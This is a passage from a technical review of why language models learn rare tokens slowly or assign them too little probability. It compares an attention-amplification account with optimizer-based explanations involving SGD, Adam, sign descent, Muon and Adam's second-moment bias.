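The two versions match only at the start. With the correction, amplification peaks at about four times the frequency ratio, then disappears as the rare token catches up.

The derivation assumes that scores stay close to zero, so it can establish only limited amplification. By time 1, the uncorrected formula predicts that the common token's score has risen by 2, and the approximation no longer holds. At time 0.05, the score has risen by only 0.1, and the exposure ratio has grown from 10 to about 11.

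Without the approximation, the surrogate loss is lowest when a token's exposure equals its probability of being the target given the query. If the query fits both tokens equally well, their exposure ratio should then equal their frequency ratio. Han and colleagues prove a similar result in the same paper when they analyse retraining on AI-generated data. In that simpler model, cross-entropy training makes the predictions in each context match the frequencies observed there.

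Persistence therefore depends entirely on the fourth assumption, and the proof uses a stronger version of it than the wording suggests. The early lead would be "not fully offset" even if only a trace of it remained, but the proof assumes that keys keep moving at their initial pace for all N steps, apart from a small residual. As a result, the exponent grows in proportion to N, and the formula gives absurd values for long training runs.

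### Whether training stops too soon

Han and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to when developers stop training. Developers watch the average loss, to which each rare token contributes little. Once the model has learned the common tokens, the average improves slowly, and developers may stop training while rare tokens are still catching up, so the early advantage only has to last until then.

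This is plausible for individual tokens. If a token makes up one in 100,000 targets and its loss is 2 nats too high, the average loss rises by only 0.00002 nats, which is too little to notice. Under plain gradient descent, the time a token's key takes to settle is also inversely proportional to the token's frequency, so some keys could still be far from where they would settle even after a very long run.

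The argument is weaker for the tail as a whole. In the web text described earlier, the rarest 97.5% of the GPT-2 vocabulary accounts for a third of all occurrences. An excess loss of 0.3 nats across those tokens would raise the average by 0.1 nats, which is large enough to notice. Developers of large language models also usually choose the length of a run in advance, based on their computing budget, instead of stopping when the loss flattens. Whether rare tokens catch up by then has to be measured.

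Stopping training early turns any learning lag into a lasting gap, even in a model with only output biases. So even if training does stop too soon, this would not show that attention is responsible. Evidence for the attention account would have to show that the gap is larger than it would be without attention's exponential weighting.

### The evidence cited for persistence

Han and colleagues acknowledge that persistence is difficult to prove in general, and cite two earlier works as support. One is *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023), which studies periods early in training when a temporary problem can cause permanent damage. Kleinman and colleagues trained networks with two parallel pathways whose outputs are summed. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 passes through the data, the other learned every feature and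 kept them all after the block ended. A block of the same length starting at pass 750 had almost no effect.

Later training does not undo the early lead in this case. But the two pathways could do the same job, so once one had learned everything, the blocked one was no longer needed. The complete network always learned the same mapping from inputs to outputs. Rare tokens differ because a model that has learned "tea" still has to learn "mead", and its errors on "mead" continue to produce gradients. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) likewise attributes the effect to a manufactured defect in one half of the network, which the other half compensates for.

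A further experiment by Kleinman and colleagues did find lasting damage to what a network could predict. They trained networks to fill in the missing entries of a table with 10,000 cells. Networks first trained for a long time on a more complex table did worse on the final one when given 2,000 of its entries, but no worse when given 3,000 or 4,000. Early training therefore did lasting harm only when the data were too sparse to determine the answer. Many rare tokens may well be in that situation, but then the scarcity of examples is an essential part of the explanation.

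Neither experiment involved tokens, attention or differences in frequency. The closest parallel to frequency is that the networks learned strong patterns in the data before weak ones, and in the two-pathway experiments they eventually learned the weak ones too, leaving no lasting gap. Some evidence also comes from language models, though it concerns whole languages instead of rare tokens. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports results consistent with these models' well-known tendencies to forget earlier training easily and to transfer well to new tasks. Neither tendency suggests that early learning becomes permanent.

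In *Adap-τ*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied matrix factorization, a method that gives every user and item a vector and scores each pair by the dot product. They derived that early in training, the squared length of an item's vector grows in proportion to the number of users who interacted with it. Longer vectors give larger dot products, so popular items tend to get higher scores.

They then trained such a model on Yelp reviews and sorted the items into ten groups by popularity. The vectors of popular items did grow much faster at first. After 500 passes through the data, vector lengths and predicted scores were still rising while recommendation quality fell. Rescaling all vectors to the same length made the results considerably fairer to unpopular items. It also improved recall, the share of relevant items that appear in the top 20 recommendations, from 6.8% to 7.1% on Yelp and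 from 4.6% to 5.4% on Amazon books.

This is decent evidence that differences in vector length can contribute to a lasting popularity bias in a dot-product model. It doesn't show that the early phase causes the bias, because the rescaling was in effect throughout training and the vectors never stopped growing. The experiments also didn't use attention. *LLM Biases* leaves out normalization on the grounds that it doesn't change the basic attention calculation, but normalization matters here because many transformers rescale each vector just before computing its key, so a longer embedding doesn't automatically produce a longer key. These models therefore already include part of the remedy that worked in *Adap-τ*.

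### From one attention head to a language model

The surrogate loss rewards a head for attending to earlier copies of the target, which limits how far the result applies to language models. Some attention heads do copy in this way, but a language model often has to predict a word that has not yet appeared in the context. Other tokens are then useful, such as "fish" for predicting "pond". The surrogate loss is undefined for these predictions because the target has no exposure.

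With the ordinary next-token loss, theory can predict the opposite. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a one-layer transformer trained with SGD. Attention starts uniform, then shifts towards distinct tokens, which appear before only one particular next token, and away from tokens that appear before many different ones, such as "the". The most common words in a text would therefore tend to lose attention.

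A frequency effect remains among the distinct tokens. If two of them predict the same next token, attention increasingly favours the one that appears more often in that situation. In the formula of Tian and colleagues, a growth factor multiplies the squared exposure ratio minus 1. If one token starts with twice the exposure and the growth factor is 5, the squared ratio minus 1 grows from 3 to 15, so the exposure ratio doubles from 2 to 4. Later, attention almost stops changing.

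This analysis supports the attention account better than Proposition 2 does, because it includes both amplification and a reason the advantage persists. But the frequency that matters is how often a token appears in one specific situation, so a word that is rare overall can gain the advantage if it is common there. The analysis also assumes very long sequences, no information about word order, and an output layer that learns much faster than attention. In experiments on Wikipedia text, first-layer attention did become concentrated and then stop changing, in both one-layer and three-layer models.

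Other results suggest that attention eventually depends more on a token's usefulness than on its frequency. Wu and colleagues studied texts in which only one token indicates the correct label. They proved that if attention settles into a stable direction, it selects that token in every text, however rare the token is. In the one-layer model from *Focus and Dilution*, described earlier, training first concentrated attention on the most common token and then reversed this.

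The link between exposure and predictions is also weaker than the surrogate implies. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several versions of a one-layer model on artificial sequences until each had almost no loss. All predicted the next token with high confidence, but they differed greatly in how much attention they gave the informative tokens. One version often gave the right answer with little attention on those tokens because its output and value matrices compensated. Raising the learning rate of the query and key matrices moved attention to the informative tokens without hurting accuracy. A head could therefore give common tokens too much exposure while the model's probabilities remained correct.

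Proposition 2 also assumes plain SGD, but the argument depends on a link between frequency and learning speed that Adam changes. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a real model has many heads and layers, which can strengthen or cancel one another's effects. They don't test the proposition experimentally, even in a recommender.

The evidence cited for language models is *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), which found that a model's output can be less varied than its training data. For example, a model may write only positive reviews of a controversial book. But that study attributes the loss of variety to alignment methods, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model further. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that training after the initial text-prediction stage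 is the most consistently identified cause. If attention were the main cause, the narrowing should be visible before that later training begins.

### A direct test

Researchers could test the proposition fairly easily on a small transformer trained with the ordinary next-token loss. With an artificial language whose probabilities are known, like the one Kar used, they could create pairs of tokens that differ in frequency but are equally useful in certain contexts. They would place both tokens in the same context equally often, swap their positions across trials, and record each head's exposure ratio throughout training. Since the counts are equal, the ratio should be 1 if attention favors neither token.

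The amplification ratio is a poor measure of bias. It exceeds 1 when the context really favours the common token, which is not a bias. Random variation between training runs also inflates it, because it is an average of ratios. If the common token gets four times the rare token's exposure in half the runs and a quarter of it in the other half, the average ratio is about 2.1, and so is the average of the reversed ratio. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio avoids this inflation, because the two halves cancel to zero.

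The training run would have to continue well after the loss on the rare tokens has stopped falling. If common tokens still got extra exposure at that point, and more of it when the frequency difference was larger, the attention account would have passed its most important test. If the extra exposure faded as the rare tokens caught up, it would be only a symptom of their slower learning. A second model with attention weights fixed at uniform values would show whether attention also affects the predictions. If the account is right, the model with trained attention should favour common continuations more strongly than the fixed one, in contexts that both models can handle and that support the common and the rare continuation equally.

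## The case that the choice of optimizer determines how far rare tokens lag

The attention account assumes plain gradient descent, under which models learn rare tokens slowly with or without attention. A rival view is that rare tokens lag so long mainly because gradient descent makes each update proportional to the gradient, and that much of the lag disappears when the optimizer takes steps of similar size for common and rare tokens.

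### A toy problem with one parameter per token

The view owes most to Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. They illustrate it with a deliberately simple problem. Each token has a single parameter w, which starts at 1 and should end at 0. Its own loss is w²/2, and the total loss weights each token by its frequency f:

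total loss = sum of f × w² / 2 over all tokens

The gradient for a token's parameter is f × w. Gradient descent with learning rate η therefore multiplies the parameter by 1 − ηf at every step, and after t steps:

w = (1 − ηf)^t

When ηf is small, the number of steps needed to reach a given error is proportional to 1/f.

Sign descent, a common stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by η. Since f is positive, it doesn't change the sign, so all parameters move at the same speed. Adam behaves almost the same way here, because f multiplies both the gradient and the running measure of gradient size that Adam divides it by.

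For tokens with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.0001, the error falls to 1% of its starting value after this many steps:

| Update rule | Frequency 0.1 | Frequency 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 1 | 44 | 46,000 |
| Gradient descent, η = 10 | 1 | 4,600 |
| Sign descent, η = 0.01 | 99 | 99 |

Raising the learning rate further doesn't solve the problem for gradient descent, because both tokens share one rate and the common token limits how high it can go. Above 20, each step overshoots zero and leaves the common token's parameter farther from zero than before, so training diverges. Just below 20, the rare token still needs about 2,300 steps.

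Sign descent keeps taking full steps even near the target, so it usually jumps back and forth around it unless the learning rate shrinks.

### SGD and Adam on real text

Kunstner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer transformer. They trained it on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103 for about 15,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. They tuned a constant learning rate separately for SGD and Adam and gave both momentum, which averages recent gradients. They sorted the vocabulary by frequency into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text.

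SGD lowered the loss on the groups of common tokens but made little or no progress on the rarest, while Adam made progress on all ten groups. The same difference appeared on text held out from training. Part of the loss on a rare token is unavoidable, but that part is the same for both optimizers, so it can't explain why Adam did so much better.

Because rare tokens together make up so much of the text, the average loss also fell slowly under SGD.

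### Ruling out other causes

If frequency causes this gap, the same gap should appear outside language. To test this, Kunstner and colleagues modified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes. They added 10,240 classes of five images each by copying digits and putting a small barcode in the corner of each copy. About half of the images then belonged to classes a thousand times rarer than the original ten.

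A small image network trained with gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. Both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps when trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally frequent, so the barcodes did not cause the difficulty. Gradient descent did eventually learn the rare half of the combined data in a much longer run.

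A similar gap between SGD and Adam appears on photographs from ImageNet. The two performed about equally well on 1,000 classes with ten images each. When the class sizes followed Zipf's law, SGD fell behind, especially on the rare classes. Even a linear model whose random inputs were unrelated to the labels learned rare classes more slowly with gradient descent than with Adam.

Adam kept its advantage when Kunstner and colleagues trained small transformers on the full dataset at every step. Training this way removes gradient noise, the random variation between batches, so Adam's advantage in those experiments can't come from coping better with that noise. Noise was a plausible explanation because a rare token is missing from many batches.

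The long lag also remained when they froze the embeddings and attention at their random starting values and trained only the output layer. Frozen attention cannot learn to favour common tokens, so this is evidence that the lag does not require trained attention, although trained attention could still add to it.

Two further experiments narrowed down which part of the update matters. Normalized gradient descent rescales the entire gradient to a fixed length, which preserves the proportions between tokens. It helped much less with rare tokens than sign descent, which discards those proportions. Giving rare tokens more weight in the loss also helped SGD, although this changes what the model is trained to predict.

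However, class imbalance alone does not slow gradient descent. If the training examples' input vectors are all at right angles to one another, the model learns each example independently, and a common class has no advantage. In the linear model, the lag disappeared when the inputs were random and centred on 0, which put them nearly at right angles, and returned when they were centred on 1, which gave them a common direction. Transformers resemble the second case because their vectors for unrelated contexts tend to point in similar directions even before training.

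Kunstner and colleagues also analysed a simple softmax classifier in which all examples of a class have the same input and different classes have inputs at right angles. They proved that, with very small steps, the loss on a class under gradient descent shrinks as 1/(frequency × time), so a class that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency. This setting favours sign descent because each class has its own parameters. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

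### How the cost grows with vocabulary size

The toy problem compares two tokens, but a language model has to learn tens of thousands. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how training time grows with the vocabulary size, d. Their model predicts the next token from the current token alone, with one weight for each pair of tokens. It is trained to minimize squared error instead of cross-entropy, which makes the progress of gradient descent easy to calculate.

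They assume that the frequency of the k-th most common token is proportional to 1/k^α, and that the successors of each token follow the same pattern. Zipf's law corresponds to α = 1, and a larger α means a thinner tail.

Under Zipf's law, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error for the k-th most common token by 1 − 1/k, so after t steps the model has learned the tokens up to roughly rank t. Ranks 10 to 100 account for about as much text as ranks 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training time therefore removes about the same amount of error, and the last part of the tail takes by far the most steps to learn.

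If ε is the share of the initial excess loss that remains, the number of steps grows with vocabulary size as follows:

| Exponent α | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | d^α | no growth |
| 1/2 | √d | d^((1−ε)/2) |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | d^α | √d |
| 1 (Zipf's law) | d^(1−ε) | √d |
| Above 1 | no growth | √d |

Sign descent learns the successors of common and rare tokens equally fast in this model, but it still slows down as the vocabulary grows. Most weights should end up near zero, because most tokens almost never follow a given token. Sign descent still moves these weights by a full step, and the resulting errors add up across the vocabulary. To keep the total error small, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/√d, so the large weights need about √d steps to reach their targets.

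For a vocabulary of 32,000, the formulas imply that gradient descent needs about 1,200 steps to reduce the excess loss to a quarter of its initial value, and sign descent about 120. Reducing it to a sixteenth takes gradient descent about 8,400 steps and sign descent about 270. With a vocabulary ten times as large, reaching a sixteenth would take gradient descent 8.7 times as many steps and sign descent 3.2 times as many.

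In a 2026 talk, *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law*, Kunstner put the speed-up at 100 times for 10,000 tokens. This figure is d divided by √d, which leaves out the constants and the target error. The full formulas give a speed-up of about 19 at a remaining error of one sixteenth, which is still large.

Kunstner and Bach checked their predictions on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Both training methods came close to the predicted curves. But the test used their simple model with full-batch updates and no momentum, so it supports the predicted effect under real token frequencies but not the exact numbers for a transformer.

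The table also shows that gradient descent scales better than sign descent when α is above 1, because a few common tokens then account for most of the loss and the rest matter little. The advantage of sign descent therefore depends on the heavy tail of text. This advantage may be somewhat smaller in practice, since real token distributions can have a thinner tail than Zipf's law implies, as in the Wikipedia sample described earlier.

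### A model that learns only token frequencies

The main limitation of that analysis is that it uses squared error, while language models train with cross-entropy. Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, kept the softmax and simplified everything else in stages. They started with a one-layer transformer trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. They froze its embeddings and attention, then removed attention and gave every token the same embedding. Finally, they replaced random batches with exact gradients. Sign descent kept a clear advantage at every stage.

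The final model has one adjustable logit per token and can learn only the overall frequencies. The earlier calculation of the first update used this same output-bias model and showed that gradient descent barely separates rare tokens from one another in that update. Yadav and colleagues prove that this remains a bottleneck for much of training.

The argument compares a token with one of twice its rank. Suppose a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens follows Zipf's law. The 5,000th token has a frequency of about 0.00002 and the 10,000th about 0.00001, so the 5,000th should get twice the probability, which requires their logits to differ by 0.69. Both logits start at zero. At a learning rate of 2, the difference can grow by only about 0.00002 per step, so it takes at least 34,000 steps to reach 0.69.

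Under sign descent, no logit has to move more than about 4.6 units from its starting point, which takes 460 steps at 0.01 units per step. In general, to reach high accuracy, gradient descent needs a number of steps almost proportional to vocabulary size if the learning rate doesn't grow with it, while the number for sign descent grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of vocabulary size. The small jumps that slow sign descent down in the squared-error model do less harm here, because a small change in a rare token's logit changes its already tiny probability by only a small percentage.

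These results assume exact gradients, but with sampled batches the outcome depends heavily on batch size. In simulations with 10,000 tokens, sign descent ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and a lower one at 32,768. Much of the problem with small batches is that they seldom contain a given rare token. A token that occurs once per 100,000 tokens appears in only about one in 1,600 batches of 64. Sign descent lowers the token's logit by a full step in every batch without the token, and raises it by a full step in the one batch that contains it.

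Yadav and colleagues also cite Sreckovic, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), who found that carefully tuned SGD can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. SGD therefore does not always have to produce the long lag. They also cite *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, which attributes much of the gap to SGD's inability to sustain large learning rates. That is compatible with the toy problem, where common tokens limit the learning rate.

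A proof for sign descent also does not establish the same result for Adam, which averages past gradients and retains some information about their size. Adam beat gradient descent by a wide margin in the frequency-only model too, but the existing theory that Yadav and colleagues examined does not explain why, because its upper bound on training time is no better for Adam than for gradient descent.

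### Muon and the learning of rare facts

Adam and sign descent adjust each parameter separately. This suits the first and last layers of a language model, where each token has its own embedding or output row. In a talk, Kunstner left open how to correct the imbalance in the middle layers, where tokens share parameters, and mentioned the optimizer Muon as a possible answer.

Muon works on whole weight matrices. A mathematical tool called the singular value decomposition splits a gradient matrix G into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value:

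G = U × S × Vᵀ

The matrices U and V contain the patterns, and S contains their strengths. Muon sets all nonzero strengths to 1, which leaves the update U × Vᵀ. In practice, it uses a fast approximation of this step and applies it to a running average of gradients.

Suppose the gradient contains a common fact's pattern at strength 0.1 and a rare fact's pattern at strength 0.0001. Gradient descent moves the weights 1,000 times as far along the common pattern, while Muon moves them equally far along both. Sign descent also evens out the two facts if their patterns occupy different entries of the matrix. But if the patterns share entries, the rare fact has little influence because the common fact almost always determines the sign.

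Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested where in a transformer this helps. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on web text and used Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. Adam always trained the embeddings and output rows. After 10,000 steps, the validation losses were:

| Attention and feed-forward matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
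|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Query and key | 3.89 |
| Value and attention output | 3.76 |
| Value, attention output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
| All | 3.57 |

The query and key matrices contributed very little to the gain. Most of it came from the other matrices, which earlier research had linked to storing facts. A model with 700 million parameters showed similar results.

Average loss doesn't show whether rare items benefited, so Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. The number of times each person appeared in training followed a power law, with a few people appearing very often and most appearing rarely. They measured how often the models got the first token of the answer right.

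SGD, Adam and Muon all reached near-perfect accuracy on the most common people. On rare people, SGD did poorly, Adam did clearly better, and Muon learned fastest and most evenly. Using Muon only for the value, attention-output and feed-forward matrices greatly improved results on rare people, while using it only for queries and keys helped little. These results are better evidence than the web-text losses because the questions are of the same kind for every person and only the frequency varies. But the test covers rare facts about people, not rare tokens, and a model can fail on a rare person even when the answer is a common word.

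They also analysed a simplified memory that stores each fact as a link between two vectors. All vectors are at right angles to one another, and training consists of one large step. In one of their examples, a fifth of the facts account for 80% of the training data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one. With 10,000 facts and a step large enough to give the best-learned fact a probability of 90%, the formulas imply roughly the following, ignoring constants:

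- Gradient descent gives the worst-learned fact a probability of about 0.02%, barely above the 0.01% of a random guess.
- Muon gives it almost 90%.
- Sign descent can match Muon if the vectors have no nonzero entries in common, but for some overlapping vectors the figure is no more than about 30%.

A single step with exact gradients is very different from a training run. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar memory over many steps. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact again falls in proportion to 1/(frequency × time). Under Muon, it falls exponentially, at nearly the same rate for every fact. Ignoring constants, with a learning rate of 1 and 10,000 facts, Muon would bring the loss on every fact to 0.01 nats in about 14 steps, while gradient descent would need about 10 million steps to reach that loss on a fact with a frequency of one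 in 100,000.

This speed requires every question to have a single certain answer, so that the model can keep raising its confidence. Li and colleagues therefore also studied training data in which some answers are random. When frequencies fall with rank as 1/k², the excess loss after T steps is at least on the order of 1/√T for gradient descent and about 1/T² for Muon, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as much training would then cut the excess loss by a factor of about 100 under Muon, but by no more than about 3 under gradient descent. Their results cover only frequencies that fall faster with rank than under Zipf's law.

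Li and colleagues also found that sign descent could match Muon if the directions that represent the facts were known in advance. In practice they aren't, and the entries of a weight matrix seldom line up with them. Their experiments on artificial data with rare classes and on Llama-style language models agreed with the predicted advantage of Muon.

### Common, middle and rare tokens inside the network

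The optimizer may also affect how a model represents tokens internally. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* divides tokens into three frequency groups, each covering a third of the text, and compares how models trained with AdamW and Muon represent these groups. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

The experiments used transformers with about 160 million parameters, trained on 3.15 billion tokens, and varied the width of their feed-forward layers. A wider layer has more dimensions available but may not use them all. One measure of the number in effective use is:

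effective dimensions = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

The variances are taken along the principal directions of the representations. If ten directions share the variance equally, the result is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance, the result is less than 1.3, however many other directions there are.

The study then fitted an exponent to describe how the number of effective dimensions grows with layer width. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the width doubles this number.

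| Token group | AdamW exponent | Muon exponent | Growth when width doubles, AdamW | Growth when width doubles, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.26 | 0.59 | 20% | 51% |
| Middle | 0.24 | 0.93 | 18% | 91% |
| Tail | 0.44 | 1.02 | 36% | 103% |

Muon made much better use of added width for rare tokens than AdamW did, and tuning AdamW's learning rate did not remove the difference. In models with about 350 million parameters, the tail exponent was 0.39 for AdamW and 1.13 for Muon. But Muon's largest gain was for the middle group, and AdamW already had a higher exponent for the tail than for the head. The results don't support the simple explanation that AdamW does worst on the rarest tokens and Muon corrects this. Several of the fits were also poor, especially AdamW's for the middle group.

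The study also tested whether AdamW merely needs more time, by comparing it with Dion, an optimizer related to Muon that can restrict each update to a limited number of patterns. After 12,000 steps, AdamW had about the same average loss as a heavily restricted version of Dion after 6,000 steps. But AdamW's exponent for rare tokens had fallen from 0.44 to 0.18 during the extra training, while Dion's was 0.40. Two models can therefore have the same average loss and still represent rare tokens differently. It is unclear whether those differences improve predictions of rare tokens, because the study measured the shape of the representations but not the loss in each group.

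### Separate learning rates for embeddings

Even with Adam, a single learning rate may not suit every layer. Maximal Update Parametrization, a popular set of rules for adjusting learning rates as a model gets wider, implies that the ratio of the embedding learning rate to the hidden-layer learning rate should grow in proportion to width. But its derivation assumes that the vocabulary stays fixed while the width grows without limit, and real vocabularies are usually much larger than the width.

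Hayou and Liu repeated the analysis with a growing vocabulary, for a linear network trained with one step of sign descent. The best ratio then grows only with the square root of width, so making a model four times as wide should double the ratio instead of quadrupling it. In transformers with a vocabulary of 32,768 and widths from 256 to 4,096, they found that the best embedding learning rate fell as width increased, whereas the older rules predict that it stays constant. They also trained a billion-parameter model, which improved significantly when the ratio was close to the square root of its width.

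In Hayou and Liu's large-batch analysis, a token's frequency multiplies every entry of its embedding gradient, so it doesn't affect the entries' signs, as in the toy problem. Rare embeddings still get less informative updates in real training, because fewer examples contribute to each one. A higher embedding learning rate doesn't change this, since it enlarges the steps for both common and rare tokens. Hayou and Liu show that large vocabularies need different settings, but they did not test whether those settings reduce the lag of rare tokens.

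### What a better update rule cannot fix

Strong evidence shows that the update rule affects how fast models learn rare tokens. The effect appears in exact calculations, image models and transformers, and in several of these cases it persists without gradient noise or trained attention. Rare tokens should therefore lag less in models trained with Adam or Muon than predicted for plain gradient descent.

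Some lag may remain whichever optimizer is used. In the toy problem, even the rarest token provides an exact gradient at every step. In the GPT-2 experiment, a batch contains about 524,000 tokens, so a token that occurs once in 10 million appears in only about one batch in 19. No optimizer can learn from contexts that are missing from the data. Five examples of a token also provide less information about where it belongs than five million would, even if the updates are equally large.

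Faster learning also doesn't guarantee the right final probabilities. Kunstner and colleagues measured loss, and Wang and colleagues measured loss and accuracy, but neither group compared the average probability the model assigns to rare tokens with how often those tokens occur. According to Kar, Adam can even settle on probabilities that are too low for rare tokens.

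## The case that adaptive optimizers and weight decay hold rare tokens below their true frequency

Adam learns rare tokens faster than gradient descent does, but it may also leave some of them with too little probability, however long training lasts. Kar attributes this to the same division that speeds up their learning. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, make a related case against weight decay, which in their experiments raised the loss on rare tokens far more than on common ones. The case against Adam is fairly strong for training with small batches, and much stronger than the case against weight decay.

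### Why the pushes no longer cancel

Under SGD, a rare token gets many small downward pushes and a few large upward ones, which cancel once its average probability is right. They don't cancel under Adam, which divides each push by the square root of a second-moment estimate. That estimate jumps when the token appears, because the gradient is then large, and shrinks until the token appears again. Adam therefore divides the large upward push by a large number and the later downward pushes by smaller and smaller ones.

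Suppose a token appears once every 100 steps, the model predicts its probability exactly, and beta2 is 0.95. The table shows how the token's output bias changes, according to Kar's formulas, under RMSProp, a version of Adam that uses the current gradient instead of an average of past ones. Gradients are in multiples of the token's probability, and step sizes are in multiples of the learning rate.

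| Moment | Gradient | Step |
|---|---|---|
| The token appears | −99 | 4.45 up |
| 1 step later | 1 | 0.05 down |
| 50 steps later | 1 | 0.16 down |
| 99 steps later | 1 | 0.50 down |
| All 99 downward steps together | 99 | 19.7 down |

The gradients add up to zero, so SGD would leave the bias where it was. RMSProp lowers it by about 15 times the learning rate in 100 steps, even though the probability was correct at the start.

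The token's probability eventually stops falling because the downward gradient equals the predicted probability and shrinks with it, while the upward step stays close to 4.5 learning rates. In this example, the steps balance again when the token gets about 22% of the probability it should have.

### How much probability a token loses

The size of the loss depends on how long the token stays away compared with how long the optimizer remembers it. Kar calls this ratio kappa:

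kappa = (1 − beta2) / (token frequency × batch size in tokens)

A rare token appears on average about once every 1/(frequency × batch size) steps, and the second-moment estimate has a memory of 1/(1 − beta2) steps. In the example, the gap between appearances is 100 steps and the memory is 20 steps, so kappa is 100/20 = 5.

When gaps are long, the last appearance accounts for nearly all of the second-moment estimate. By the end of the gap, the estimate has shrunk by a factor of exp(kappa), and the divisor, its square root, by a factor of exp(kappa/2). Averaged over the whole gap, this makes the downward steps larger by a factor of 2(exp(kappa/2) − 1)/kappa than they would be with a constant divisor. The predicted probability has to fall by the same factor before the steps balance:

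predicted probability / true frequency = kappa / (2(exp(kappa/2) − 1))

| Kappa | Predicted probability as a share of true frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 3% |

The learning rate does not appear in the formula because it scales the upward and downward steps equally. Lowering it only makes the probability approach the wrong value more slowly. Halving the batch size has the same effect as doubling 1 − beta2.

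Sign descent is even worse, because Kar proves that in a model with only output biases, it lowers the logit of every token that appears in fewer than half of the batches. These logits fall at a constant average rate and never level off. The proofs that sign descent learns rare tokens quickly avoid this problem by assuming exact gradients.

### Which training runs are affected

The bias becomes substantial when kappa exceeds 1. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, list a beta2 of 0.95 for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.999 for Google's older model BERT. Kappa exceeds 1 for tokens below these frequencies:

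| Batch size | Beta2 = 0.95 | Beta2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.000012 | 0.00000024 |
| 4 million tokens | 0.0000000125 | 0.00000000025 |

In the web text described earlier, the rarest 97.5% of the GPT-2 vocabulary had an average frequency of about 0.0000068. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and a beta2 of 0.95, a token of that frequency has a kappa of 1.8, and the formula predicts that the model will assign it 62% of the right probability. With a batch of 4 million tokens, only tokens that occur fewer than about 130 times in the 10 billion tokens would cross the threshold. The effect therefore almost disappears in large-scale pretraining, as Kar acknowledges.

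Adam adds a small constant, epsilon, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and this may protect even those tokens. In a batch of 4 million tokens, one occurrence of a token changes the gradient of its output bias by 0.00000025, which adds less than 0.0000001 to the divisor. Llama 2 used an epsilon of 0.00001, more than a hundred times as large. With that epsilon, the divisor would stay nearly constant, and Adam would update the token much as SGD does, without Adam's usual bias or extra speed. GPT-3's epsilon was a thousand times smaller than Llama 2's and would offer little protection.

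Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of texts, often uses small batches, so many more tokens can cross the threshold. But Kar didn't test fine-tuning, and the size of the effect is hard to predict. The threshold is 50 times lower with a beta2 of 0.999 than with 0.95. Fine-tuning runs also tend to be short, use low learning rates, and start from the model's existing probabilities, so they may stop well before the end point that the formula gives.

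### An older counterexample

The problem is a special case of a known flaw in Adam. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed that Adam can converge to the wrong value even when there is only one parameter. In their example, the parameter can range from −1 to 1. Its gradient is a large positive number, such as 3, at every third step and −1 at the other two. The average gradient is positive, so the parameter should fall to −1.

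With a beta2 of 0.1, RMSProp lowers the parameter by 1.05 times the learning rate at the large gradient, then raises it by 0.76 and 0.97 times the learning rate over the next two steps. The two increases outweigh the decrease, so the parameter ends up at 1, the worst possible value. The logit of a rare token has the same pattern of gradients with the signs reversed.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the highest second-moment estimate so far. This divisor can never shrink, so once it stops growing, upward and downward pushes are divided by the same number. In Kar's model, AMSGrad ends at the right probability. But one exceptionally large gradient can permanently reduce a parameter's step size.

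The original counterexample covered only some combinations of Adam's settings, although these include the usual ones. Heilman and Mohanty extended it to all fixed values of beta2 and of beta1, the constant for the average of past gradients. The gradients in their version never exceed 3 in size. The result also holds for AdamW, and for Adam when the gradients come in random order, so the flaw doesn't require extreme gradients or a perfectly regular pattern. They note that Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad.

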